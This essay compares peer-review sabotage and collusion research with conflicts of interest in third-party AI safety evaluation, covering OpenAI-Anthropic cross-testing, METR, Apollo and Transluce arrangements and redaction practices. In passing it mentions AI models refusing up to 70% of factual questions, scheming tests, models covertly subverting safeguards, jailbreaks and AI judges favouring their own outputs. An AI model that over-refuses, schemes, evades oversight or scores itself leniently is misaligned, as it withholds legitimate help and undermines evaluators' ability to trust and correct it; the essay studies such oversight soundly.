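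A conference loses little when a slightly weaker paper replaces a slightly stronger one near the cutoff. But a safety evaluator that passes a system just short of a well-chosen standard has given a false pass. So small effects on conference averages are weak evidence that collusion between evaluators and developers would be harmless.

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of dishonesty, and their results seem to contradict D'Andrea and O'Dwyer. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, boosting allies changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, and marking down competitors changed only 0.7%. But boosting allies reduced the total value of accepted papers by only about 0.2%. Marking down competitors reduced it by 1.5% when every author could submit the same number of papers, and by 13.5% when low scores also reduced how many papers an author could submit later.

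Part of the difference comes from how often each kind of dishonesty occurred. Reviewers sabotaged competitors about 10% of the time under the equal limit, while random assignment meant that allies wrote fewer than 1% of all reviews. The loss of value per dishonest review was similar for both kinds.

The acceptance rule also matters. Li and colleagues' conferences fill a fixed number of places, so when sabotage pushes out a good paper, a worse one takes its place. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer's journal applies a standard and has no fixed number of places, so a good paper that is rejected goes unpublished without a worse one replacing it. Safety evaluation is closer to the journal, because failing one system does not oblige anyone to pass another. Wrongly failing a system still does harm, but it does not put an unsafe one on the market.

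### Where bad referees come from

Thurner and Hanel fix the share of bad referees at the start of each run. Other models let it depend on how authors and referees respond to incentives. These models are difficult to combine because they measure damage in different ways and because, as Feliciani and colleagues found, researchers in this field had made few attempts to integrate their models. The other models can still show whether strictness remains important when referees have other motives.

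Squazzoni and Gandelli (2013), in *Opening the Black-Box of Peer Review*, simulated 200 scientists who acted as authors or referees. A reliable referee estimates a paper's quality with small errors. An unreliable one spends less effort and rates the paper at roughly a tenth of its true quality, or at nearly double. Squazzoni and Gandelli compared three rules for when a referee is reliable. Under "no reciprocity", reliability is random. Under "indirect reciprocity", scientists review reliably if the journal accepted their own last paper, and unreliably otherwise. Under "fairness", they review reliably if their last paper received an accurate review, whether or not the journal accepted it. The table gives the percentage of errors compared with an ideal selection.

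| Papers published | No reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 25.3% | 15.7% |
| 25% | 28.0% | 43.1% | 19.5% |

When the journal publishes most papers, the referees' motives hardly matter. When it publishes a quarter, errors are more than twice as common under indirect reciprocity as under fairness. Some of the increase towards the bottom of the table is expected, because even random selection picks most of the deserving papers if it accepts 75% of submissions. But that cannot explain why indirect reciprocity goes from the best rule to the worst. Under this rule, a stricter journal creates more careless referees, and one that rejects three quarters of its authors makes most of them careless.

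These results support the link between strictness and damage, and add revenge for earlier rejections as a second reason for it. That reason applies poorly to AI, because most third-party evaluators do not build frontier models and have no earlier rejection to avenge. The fairness results are more encouraging, because they suggest that people who care whether a judgement was accurate, even when it went against them, can keep a selective system working.

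Righi and Takács studied referees who are merely unwilling to make an effort. Each of their 1,200 scientists chooses whether to write good or bad papers and whether to review carefully. A careful review takes time but identifies a paper's quality perfectly, while a careless one takes no effort and amounts to a coin toss, like the verdict of Thurner and Hanel's random referee. Scientists gradually copy whichever strategy is most successful. In the basic version, bad papers and careless reviews take over completely. If reviews are random, a bad paper is as likely to be published as a good one and takes less work.

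This goes further than Thurner and Hanel's result, because carelessness spreads from part of the population to everyone. But in another version of the model, Righi and Takács gave authors a bonus that grew with the journal's record of publishing good papers. Nearly everyone began to write good papers, while reviewers still made decisions at random. The journal therefore published excellent work even though its reviews did not select for quality. Similarly, a run of safe AI releases does not show that evaluators are careful, since developers may have built safe systems for other reasons.

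Righi and Takács also found that authors were more likely to write good papers when the journal accepted any paper with one favourable review and had room for most submissions. In these simulations, publication always revealed a paper's true quality, so authors who wrote bad papers lost their reputation. An AI regulator could not safely copy this approach, because some dangerous capabilities may stay hidden after release and others may come to light only after they have harmed the public.

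*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) also treats careful reviewing as hard for journals to obtain. In its mathematical models, where authors submit partly reveals what they privately think of their work, so selection begins before any referee sees the paper. Journals generally don't pay referees, so they can't offer higher wages when reviewers are scarce, and a feedback loop can then threaten the whole system. Developers and funders do pay many AI evaluators, which can ease a shortage but also creates the financial ties that journals largely avoid.

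*The peer review game* (Bianchi, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2018) models 500 scientists who each divide a limited number of hours between their own paper and a review. The journal publishes the quarter of papers with the highest estimated quality. Spending more time on a paper improves it, and reviewers who spend less than six hours on a review make larger errors. Selfish scientists put all their time into their own papers, and as a result the journal rejects 57.6% of the papers that deserve to be in the top quarter.

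Bianchi and colleagues describe this selection as approximately random, but it rejected a smaller share of deserving papers than a lottery would. A journal that picked a quarter of its papers by lottery would reject 75% of the deserving ones. Even so, the model supports the view that self-interest can badly weaken selection without spite or favouritism, just by taking time away from reviewing.

It gives much less support to the idea that poor reviewing always lowers average quality. The selfish scientists' journal scored 0.60 for quality, on a scale from 0 for the worst scenario to 1 for the best, because they had spent so much time on their own papers. In another scenario, scientists rewarded fair treatment by spending more time on reviews, and judged fairness by comparing their papers with a relatively low standard of published work. The journal then rejected only 27.9% of deserving papers,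 but its quality score was 0.00 because nobody had spent much time writing the papers.

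## When the judge is a competitor

In Thurner and Hanel's model, rational referees reject papers better than their own for fear of being outshone. Experimenters have tested whether real people do the same by having them compete for a prize and score each other's work.

### The Art Exhibition Game

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) describes an experiment on peer review that used pictures instead of scientific papers. Participants drew images on a computer, submitted them to an exhibition of their choice, and anonymously reviewed other people's images. An image with high enough scores went on display and earned its author money. In one version of the game, every displayed image earned a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the successful authors shared the reward, so each additional image on display left less for the others.

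One of the experimenters writes in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that the 144 participants each reviewed three images per round on a scale from 0 to 10. Under competition, some reviewers deliberately gave lower scores to images submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed with each other less.

To measure quality independently, the experimenters collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people outside the game. Competition made the images more varied and innovative and raised the rejection rate. But the displayed images were no better on average, because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones. Without competition, more poor images got in. In safety evaluation terms, competing judges produced more false fails and fewer false passes.

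### Rivals in 511 design contests

Laboratory games last about an hour and involve strangers, whereas *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) examines ten years of contests at Threadless, a company that prints T-shirts designed by members of its online community. About 75,000 designers gave 38 million anonymous ratings, from zero to five stars, to designs in 511 weekly contests.

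Designers rated entries both in weeks when they competed and in weeks when they did not. Riedl and colleagues compared each designer's ratings between the two kinds of weeks, as well as the ratings competitors and non-competitors gave the same design. These comparisons largely separate the effect of rivalry from designers' general harshness and from differences in quality between designs.

On average, there was no sabotage. Designers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give zero stars when they were competing. But the average combined kindness towards weak designers with hostility between strong ones. If we measure skill by the average rating of a designer's earlier work, the estimates give

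change in the chance of a zero-star rating = −7.1 + 1.2 × (rater's skill) + 1.9 × (target's skill),

in percentage points. For two designers of equal skill, the change is zero at about 2.3 stars, which is close to the average skill in the data. Two designers with a skill of 1 are about 4 points less likely to give each other zero stars when they compete, and two with a skill of 4 are about 5 points more likely.

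In 2005, Threadless raised the prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning. Before the change, competing made designers 3.7 percentage points less likely to give zero stars, but afterwards only 1.5 points less likely. The larger prize therefore made competitors harsher, although on average they were still more lenient than non-competitors.

Riedl and colleagues estimate that these small shifts from sabotage changed the winner in 12% of contests, and in 25% of close ones. If the pattern holds for AI, the most capable developers have the most reason to mark each other down, because they are each other's nearest rivals. However, T-shirt designers have much less money at stake than AI companies do, and much less reputation to lose if someone catches them.

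### Most people cheat a little

In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) put 140 people into groups of five and asked them to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. Everyone then scored all five answer sheets, including their own, from 0 to 10. The person with the highest total in each group won 500 Swedish kronor, and the others received 50.

A player who cared only about winning would give themselves 10 and everyone else 0. Only eight people, or 5.7%, did so. On average, players gave themselves 7.14 and their rivals 4.32. Some of this gap may be honest overconfidence, but it still favours the judge.

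The best player in a group, according to a separate objective score, won 38% of the time, and the worst never won. If everyone had cheated fully, all five totals would have tied and a random draw would have picked the winner, giving each player a 20% chance. The scores were therefore biased but still contained useful information. Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which people dislike being seen as cheats, so they exaggerate only as much as they think the prize justifies. The researchers also told half the players that everyone would see the objective scores at the end. The best player won slightly more often in those groups, but the experiment was too small to establish an effect.

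Thurner and Hanel's rational referee is too selfish to describe most people. A model with many mildly biased judges may be more realistic than one with a few completely selfish ones.

### Catching strategic judges

People may not know at first how to cheat well. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) told 55 students to manipulate a ranking game, because many students would have behaved honestly in real grading. The experiment therefore shows how people manipulate when they try, but not how many would try.

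Each student played one of 20 contestants, whose entries had true values from 1 to 20. Students saw the values of four other contestants and ranked them, knowing that the combined rankings would decide everyone's final place. In the first round, half of those whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% ranked their closest competitors last, behind contestants far above or below themselves. This strategy differs from Thurner and Hanel's rule, under which a referee is as hostile to a paper far better than their own as to one slightly better.

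Stelmakh and colleagues also designed a statistical test to detect such behaviour. It measures how much each reviewer's ranking helps that reviewer's own entry, compared with a random ranking. It then repeats the calculation many times with the entries reassigned to different reviewers. If the rankings help the reviewers' real entries much more than the reassigned ones, the test signals manipulation.

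The test worked well only when it also had impartial rankings of the same entries. In the first four rounds, it detected manipulation in 57% to 100% of trials with those rankings and in at most 17% without them. In the fifth round, when students played against each other instead of against honest computer players, it detected manipulation in less than 10% of trials either way. The researchers attribute this mainly to an unlucky assignment of entries.

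For AI, this suggests that comparing rival developers' verdicts only with each other would reveal little, and that someone with no stake in the outcome should run the same tests. Even then, two developers who test each other once provide far less data than a class of students, so a statistical test could rarely tell bias from an honest difference of opinion.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

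In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that they could test how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user challenged them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided false statements but made the models less useful. In tests for scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best.

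Anthropic also rated its rival favorably, judging o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Its main concern was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes cooperated with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also lists o4-mini among the models more willing to do so.

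Neither company simply failed its competitor, but the exercise gave them little reason to. The models were already on sale, so a bad verdict could not delay their release, and both companies had newer models out by the time the results appeared. The companies also knew that they were about to publish reports on each other's models. Bianchi and colleagues describe an online experiment in which authors and reviewers cooperated more when reviewers' behaviour was public. The mutual praise could reflect honest testing, politeness or a wish to avoid retaliation, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

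The comparison was also uneven for reasons unrelated to rivalry. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models. Attacks tailored to one model may miss another's weaknesses, so this test probably overstated Claude's robustness. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

The arrangement was also fragile. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests because of a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A developer can evaluate a rival's model in depth only while the rival permits it, and commercial disputes between competitors are common.

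### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

An evaluator that doesn't build a competing model may still have a financial tie to a competitor. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a startup that develops tools for working out why AI models behave as they do. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

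The investment and the assessment agreement are both public, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026) calls Goodfire "Anthropic-backed", but that could describe either the original investment or a current holding. If Anthropic still owns shares, the voluntary AEF-1 standard for independent evaluations would require Goodfire to disclose them.

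Even if Anthropic currently holds a stake in Goodfire, that would not clearly push Goodfire towards a harsh verdict on OpenAI's models. Anthropic might gain as a competitor if Goodfire found serious faults in them. As a shareholder, it would gain from anything that made Goodfire more valuable, including a good relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI explored an acquisition that would have valued Goodfire at more than $5 billion, which could have been very profitable for Goodfire's investors. The tie to Anthropic and the possible sale to OpenAI may therefore influence Goodfire in opposite directions, and nothing published shows that either has affected an assessment.

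Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four organisations credible choices but objects that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Bias without a motive

A judge can also favour their own side without planning to gain from it. An experiment on hiring shows how to tell this bias from deliberate self-interest. In *HirePeer*, Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues paid 170 online workers to correct a product review and then rank it against others. Every worker had the same review, which truly ranked sixth, and each could earn a bonus if it finished in the top five.

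Workers who received no special explanation placed their own review at 4.3 on average, while those told that their ranking could not affect their review's final position placed it at 5.5. Removing the possible gain cut the exaggeration by about 70%. The remaining half a position may reflect attachment to their own work, honest mistakes or doubt about what they had been told. Telling workers that the system would prevent them from cheating had almost no effect.

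The same distinction matters when developers use AI models as judges. An AI judge may show self-preference, meaning it scores its own answers, or those of closely related models, higher than equally good answers from other models. It can do this without knowing who benefits from the score. To distinguish self-preference from a strategic motive, a researcher could keep the answers the same and change only what the judge is told about the consequences. Self-preference should remain, while strategic scoring should change with the stakes, as it did among the workers.

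Self-preference can also cause false passes, which rivalry between developers tends not to do. Suppose an AI judge adds half a point to answers from its own developer's models, and the pass mark is 7 out of 10. A model from that developer then passes with answers worth 6.5, while a rival's model still needs 7. A judge from another developer would remove this advantage but may have its own biases.

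However, errors can favour the tester for reasons other than self-preference. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Those mistakes had distorted the comparison, but they alone do not show that the grader preferred OpenAI's models.

### Which error does rivalry cause?

A competitor gains by failing a good rival. Suppose that a share g of verdicts comes from hostile competitors who fail every system. Let e be the probability that an honest evaluator fails a safe system, and m, as before, the probability that they miss an unsafe one. With one verdict per system,

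P(false fail) = g + (1 − g) × e

P(false pass) = (1 − g) × m.

The previous section's example had ten unsafe systems in 1,000 and honest evaluators who miss 5% of them. If hostile competitors give 10% of the verdicts, they wrongly fail 99 of the 990 safe systems. The average number of unsafe systems that pass falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45, whereas the same share of lenient verdicts raised it to 1.45.

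False fails delay useful products and may also drive out weaker competitors. Threadless designers who received one standard deviation more sabotage than average were about 16% less likely to enter the next contest if they were in the bottom fifth for skill, but about 12% more likely if they were in the top fifth. Similarly, a large AI company could probably survive a hostile verdict more easily than a new company could.

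Rivalry also works differently in AI. A jealous journal referee fears the same quality they are supposed to judge, because a better paper is a greater threat. An AI developer evaluating a rival's model is supposed to judge its safety, but fears its capability or popularity. A hostile competitor therefore has a reason to fail a capable model whether or not it is safe, and will sometimes stop a dangerous one for the wrong reason.

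Competitors could still cause false passes if they were indifferent to poor work, and in the peer review models this indifference causes most of the harm. The Threadless designers behaved somewhat like this, sparing weak rivals the zero-star ratings their work deserved. A developer might similarly pass an unsafe model that posed no commercial threat. This is less likely with the most capable models, which compete directly with the judge's own.

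Trading leniency is a more serious possibility. Imagine two developers who regularly judge each other's new models, with each verdict deciding whether the other may release. A developer gains G from releasing its own model and loses L when its rival releases one. If both pass everything, each earns G − L per round. If both fail everything, each earns nothing. A developer that breaks the arrangement, by failing its rival while its own model passes, earns G once and then nothing, because the rival retaliates in every later round. If each round is worth δ times as much as the one before it, mutual leniency pays when

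(G − L) / (1 − δ) ≥ G, which simplifies to δ ≥ L / G.

If a developer gains 10 from a release and its rival loses 4, the arrangement lasts as long as the next round is worth at least 40% of the present one. This condition doesn't depend on safety, so unsafe models pass along with safe ones. An accident that damaged the whole industry would make leniency less attractive, because it would increase the rival's loss from unsafe models.

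The 2025 exercise did not meet these conditions, since neither company's verdict controlled a release. A law that gave competitors such power could create those conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that when review scores control access, reviewers become competitors, and sabotage and collusion reinforce each other. But reviewers can trade favors only if each has something to offer. In the conference simulation by Xing and Brian, only reviewers with a submission could join a collusion ring, because the others had no paper to exchange. Most third-party evaluators have no frontier model awaiting a rival's approval, so a developer that wanted leniency from them would have to offer something else.

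## What evaluators gain from a favourable verdict

A developer can pay these evaluators, hire them again, let them test unreleased models, give them free computing and offer their staff jobs, though it has no verdict of its own to give them in return. The evaluators it employs also depend on it for their careers and may own its shares. Most people who judge frontier models therefore gain something from staying on good terms with the developer, but we cannot tell from this how often the gain changes a verdict.

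Let x be the share of verdicts that come from evaluators with something to gain, and k the proportion of those verdicts in which the evaluator gives way and is lenient. If nobody else is lenient, the share of lenient verdicts, f in the earlier formula for false passes, is

f = x × k.

If every evaluator has something to gain and one in ten gives way (f = 10%), the chance of a false pass in the earlier example rises from 5% to 14.5%. If only one in a hundred gives way, it rises to about 6%. Contracts, funding pages and conflict-of-interest policies contain plenty of evidence about how many evaluators have something to gain (x), but very little about how many of those give way (k).

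### Fees and repeat work

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both. Some decline the offer, and payment never depends on the result.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

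Even if an evaluator's fee does not depend on its verdict, its next contract might. Suppose an evaluator does one assessment a year for a developer, which renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable verdict and 60% of the time after a harsh one. An evaluator that is always favourable can expect 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 further contracts, while one that is harsh this year and favourable afterwards can expect 0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6. On average, the harsh verdict loses the evaluator three years' fees, or three years of access if it works unpaid. These renewal rates are invented, and no developer appears to have published real ones.

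OpenAI often works with the same evaluators more than once. Apollo had already worked with the company on several studies, including a test of its methods for training models not to scheme. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and a plan for a fuller assessment in early 2027. The two organisations have not settled the details of the fuller assessment, so Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, may be finishing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second.

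Apollo's finances have also become more commercial. From 2023 it received philanthropic support, including a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It has raised money from investors and set up a product team, which is building tools to monitor AI coding agents. Its first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. Its published conflict rules cover grants and investments from such companies but do not mention product sales.

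Apollo has tried to limit the pressure from investors. It has reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research. But a company with a product to sell has more reason to value developers' goodwill than a grant-funded research group does.

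### Access and free computing

METR is funded mainly by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of models that they normally charge for by the token, a small unit of text. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

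OpenAI counts free use of its models as a form of compensation, while METR lists free tokens separately from compensation. Either way, the tokens save METR money it would otherwise have to raise. METR doesn't include their cash value in its public account of its funding, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they would be to replace.

Access to unreleased models matters more, because no donor can buy it elsewhere. Without it, METR could still evaluate released models, as it has done with those from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the developer's involvement, but it could test nothing else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

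An evaluator who wants to study those earlier stages has to be invited, and can soften a report in the hope of being asked back. Bak-Coleman points out that the AEF-1 standard cannot deal with this problem. An evaluator who does this can still meet the standard's conditions.

### What METR disclosed about its own process

The most detailed evidence that good relations affect an evaluator's work comes from METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* followed a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. Some earlier agreements had given developers that right.

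METR said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have dropped out without the public knowing.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction publicly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a public note. METR had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it says this was because it needed strong working relationships with the companies.

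The relationships also affected what METR chose to write. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, for information, not approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments.

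METR writes, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." The choices it describes are compatible with that, since a careful evaluator might well drop a weak and marginal claim about anyone. But if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, the report could slightly favour the companies even if every sentence in it was accurate. Readers can't check whether METR was stricter, because they haven't seen the claims it left out.

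METR had clearer disclosure rights for a later study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

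That reason is plausible in a competitive industry, but outsiders must still trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The right to disclose redactions lets readers see how much trust a report requires, but it does not let them check the conclusions.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire involve several of these incentives. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. The table compares the four agreements, using Transluce's terms, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

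| Evaluator | Funding and payment | Work at OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; donations, no money from AI companies, free tokens | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation with investors; generally charges market fees | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly subvert safeguards and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
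| Transluce | Nonprofit; no payment for this pilot, but OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Editorial control, but no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Startup with private investors | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

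Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, which may be valuable but involves less independent judgement of the company. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. That weakens the suspicion that Goodfire hopes to sell itself to the company it is assessing, although a better offer could still come.

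The new agreements give evaluators better publication terms than those OpenAI described a year earlier. In the sample contracts it published in November 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing research from the work, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but assessors still needed its permission to publish unfavourable findings. Under the new agreements, Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

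Some restrictions on publication remain. Transluce's staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

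OpenAI also has a say in who assesses it, because it must approve the Transluce staff in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening can exclude people with a financial stake in a rival, but also difficult critics. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Cool-off periods usually restrict moves between two organisations for a set time, which would make the prospect of a job less immediate.

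Outside critics have focused on evaluators' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims.

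The evaluators have been critical too. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research had called employee-equivalent access necessary for meaningful testing, and warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. It then accepted an OpenAI pilot with narrower access. On 4 December, its head of research complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

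Apollo accepted terms below its own standard, which suggests that access is attractive enough for an evaluator to compromise. But it also complained in public during the pilot, so it seems willing to annoy the company that grants access.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Continuous work would change evaluators' incentives as well as their coverage. An evaluator on a six-week pilot depends on the developer to invite it back, while one with a long fixed term could publish several critical reports before the developer could end the arrangement.

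### Jobs, shares and former employers

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, so evaluators may later work for a company they have assessed. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The relevant question on the AEF-1 checklist is only whether evaluators simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors, so the correct answer was "No". METR had itself made the tie public in the process disclosures that Bak-Coleman cites, even though the checklist did not require it.

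The checklist also doesn't cover past jobs. A former OpenAI employee who had recently joined METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

An evaluator's ties to a company do not all encourage leniency. Someone negotiating for a job there has an obvious reason to please the company. A former employee may be lenient out of loyalty to old colleagues or because they still own shares, but one who left over a dispute may want to publicise how bad things were. Which way a tie biases an evaluator depends on facts that a checklist of employers would not contain, such as whether the person still owns shares and on what terms they left.

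Donors' investments can also tie an evaluation organisation to the industry. METR bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the ban as worded does not exclude donors who have only invested in an AI company. Such a donor might prefer a lenient report for financial reasons, or might have donated because they wanted a strict evaluator. METR promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove, and under its policy it considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

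### The developer's own employees

A developer would find it hard to apply Apollo's rule on financial interests to its own staff. Technology companies commonly pay people partly in shares, so the rule could exclude many of the employees who test the models. No published source appears to show how many of these employees hold equity, or how much.

Owning shares in the company gives an employee reason to fear both failing a safe model and passing an unsafe one. Suppose a tester owns shares worth $1 million, and failing a model would delay its release and lower the share price by 1%, which would cost the tester $10,000. Suppose also that passing an unsafe model could cause a scandal that halved the share price. The expected cost of passing it is then $500,000 multiplied by the probability of the scandal. The two costs are equal when that probability is 2%, and below 2% the tester has a financial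 incentive to pass the model.

Owning equity may encourage an employee to stop a model that seems likely to embarrass the company, but it gives much less reason to stop one that could cause very rare harm, or harm that nobody could trace back to the company. Some of the worst outcomes in AI safety are improbable in any single release, and most of the loss would fall on outsiders.

Release deadlines add pressure even for staff without shares. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of about 110 days between major model releases. A six-week assessment would take up nearly 40% of that interval. An employee can often accept a shorter test without anyone noticing, but has to ask colleagues to wait if they want more time.

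Deadlines also affect outside evaluators. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's concern about its short evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A rushed evaluator can produce a favourable result without wanting one, because a test that stops early is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to falsely indicate one.

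Loyalty is harder to measure than money or time. An employee who has spent a year making a model safer may struggle to conclude that the work failed, much as the HirePeer workers overrated their own review even when they had nothing to gain. But loyalty can also make people speak up, especially if they believe their colleagues are abandoning the company's principles.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

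In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. The dispute over their dismissal shows how hard it can be to separate career risk from legitimate discipline. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports each person's account of the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above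 OpenAI's near-term interests.

OpenAI disputes this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's statement that a thorough investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

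The researchers denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press. In a joint letter, they wrote that such abrupt dismissals were damaging a culture of open disagreement, and that current employees were afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

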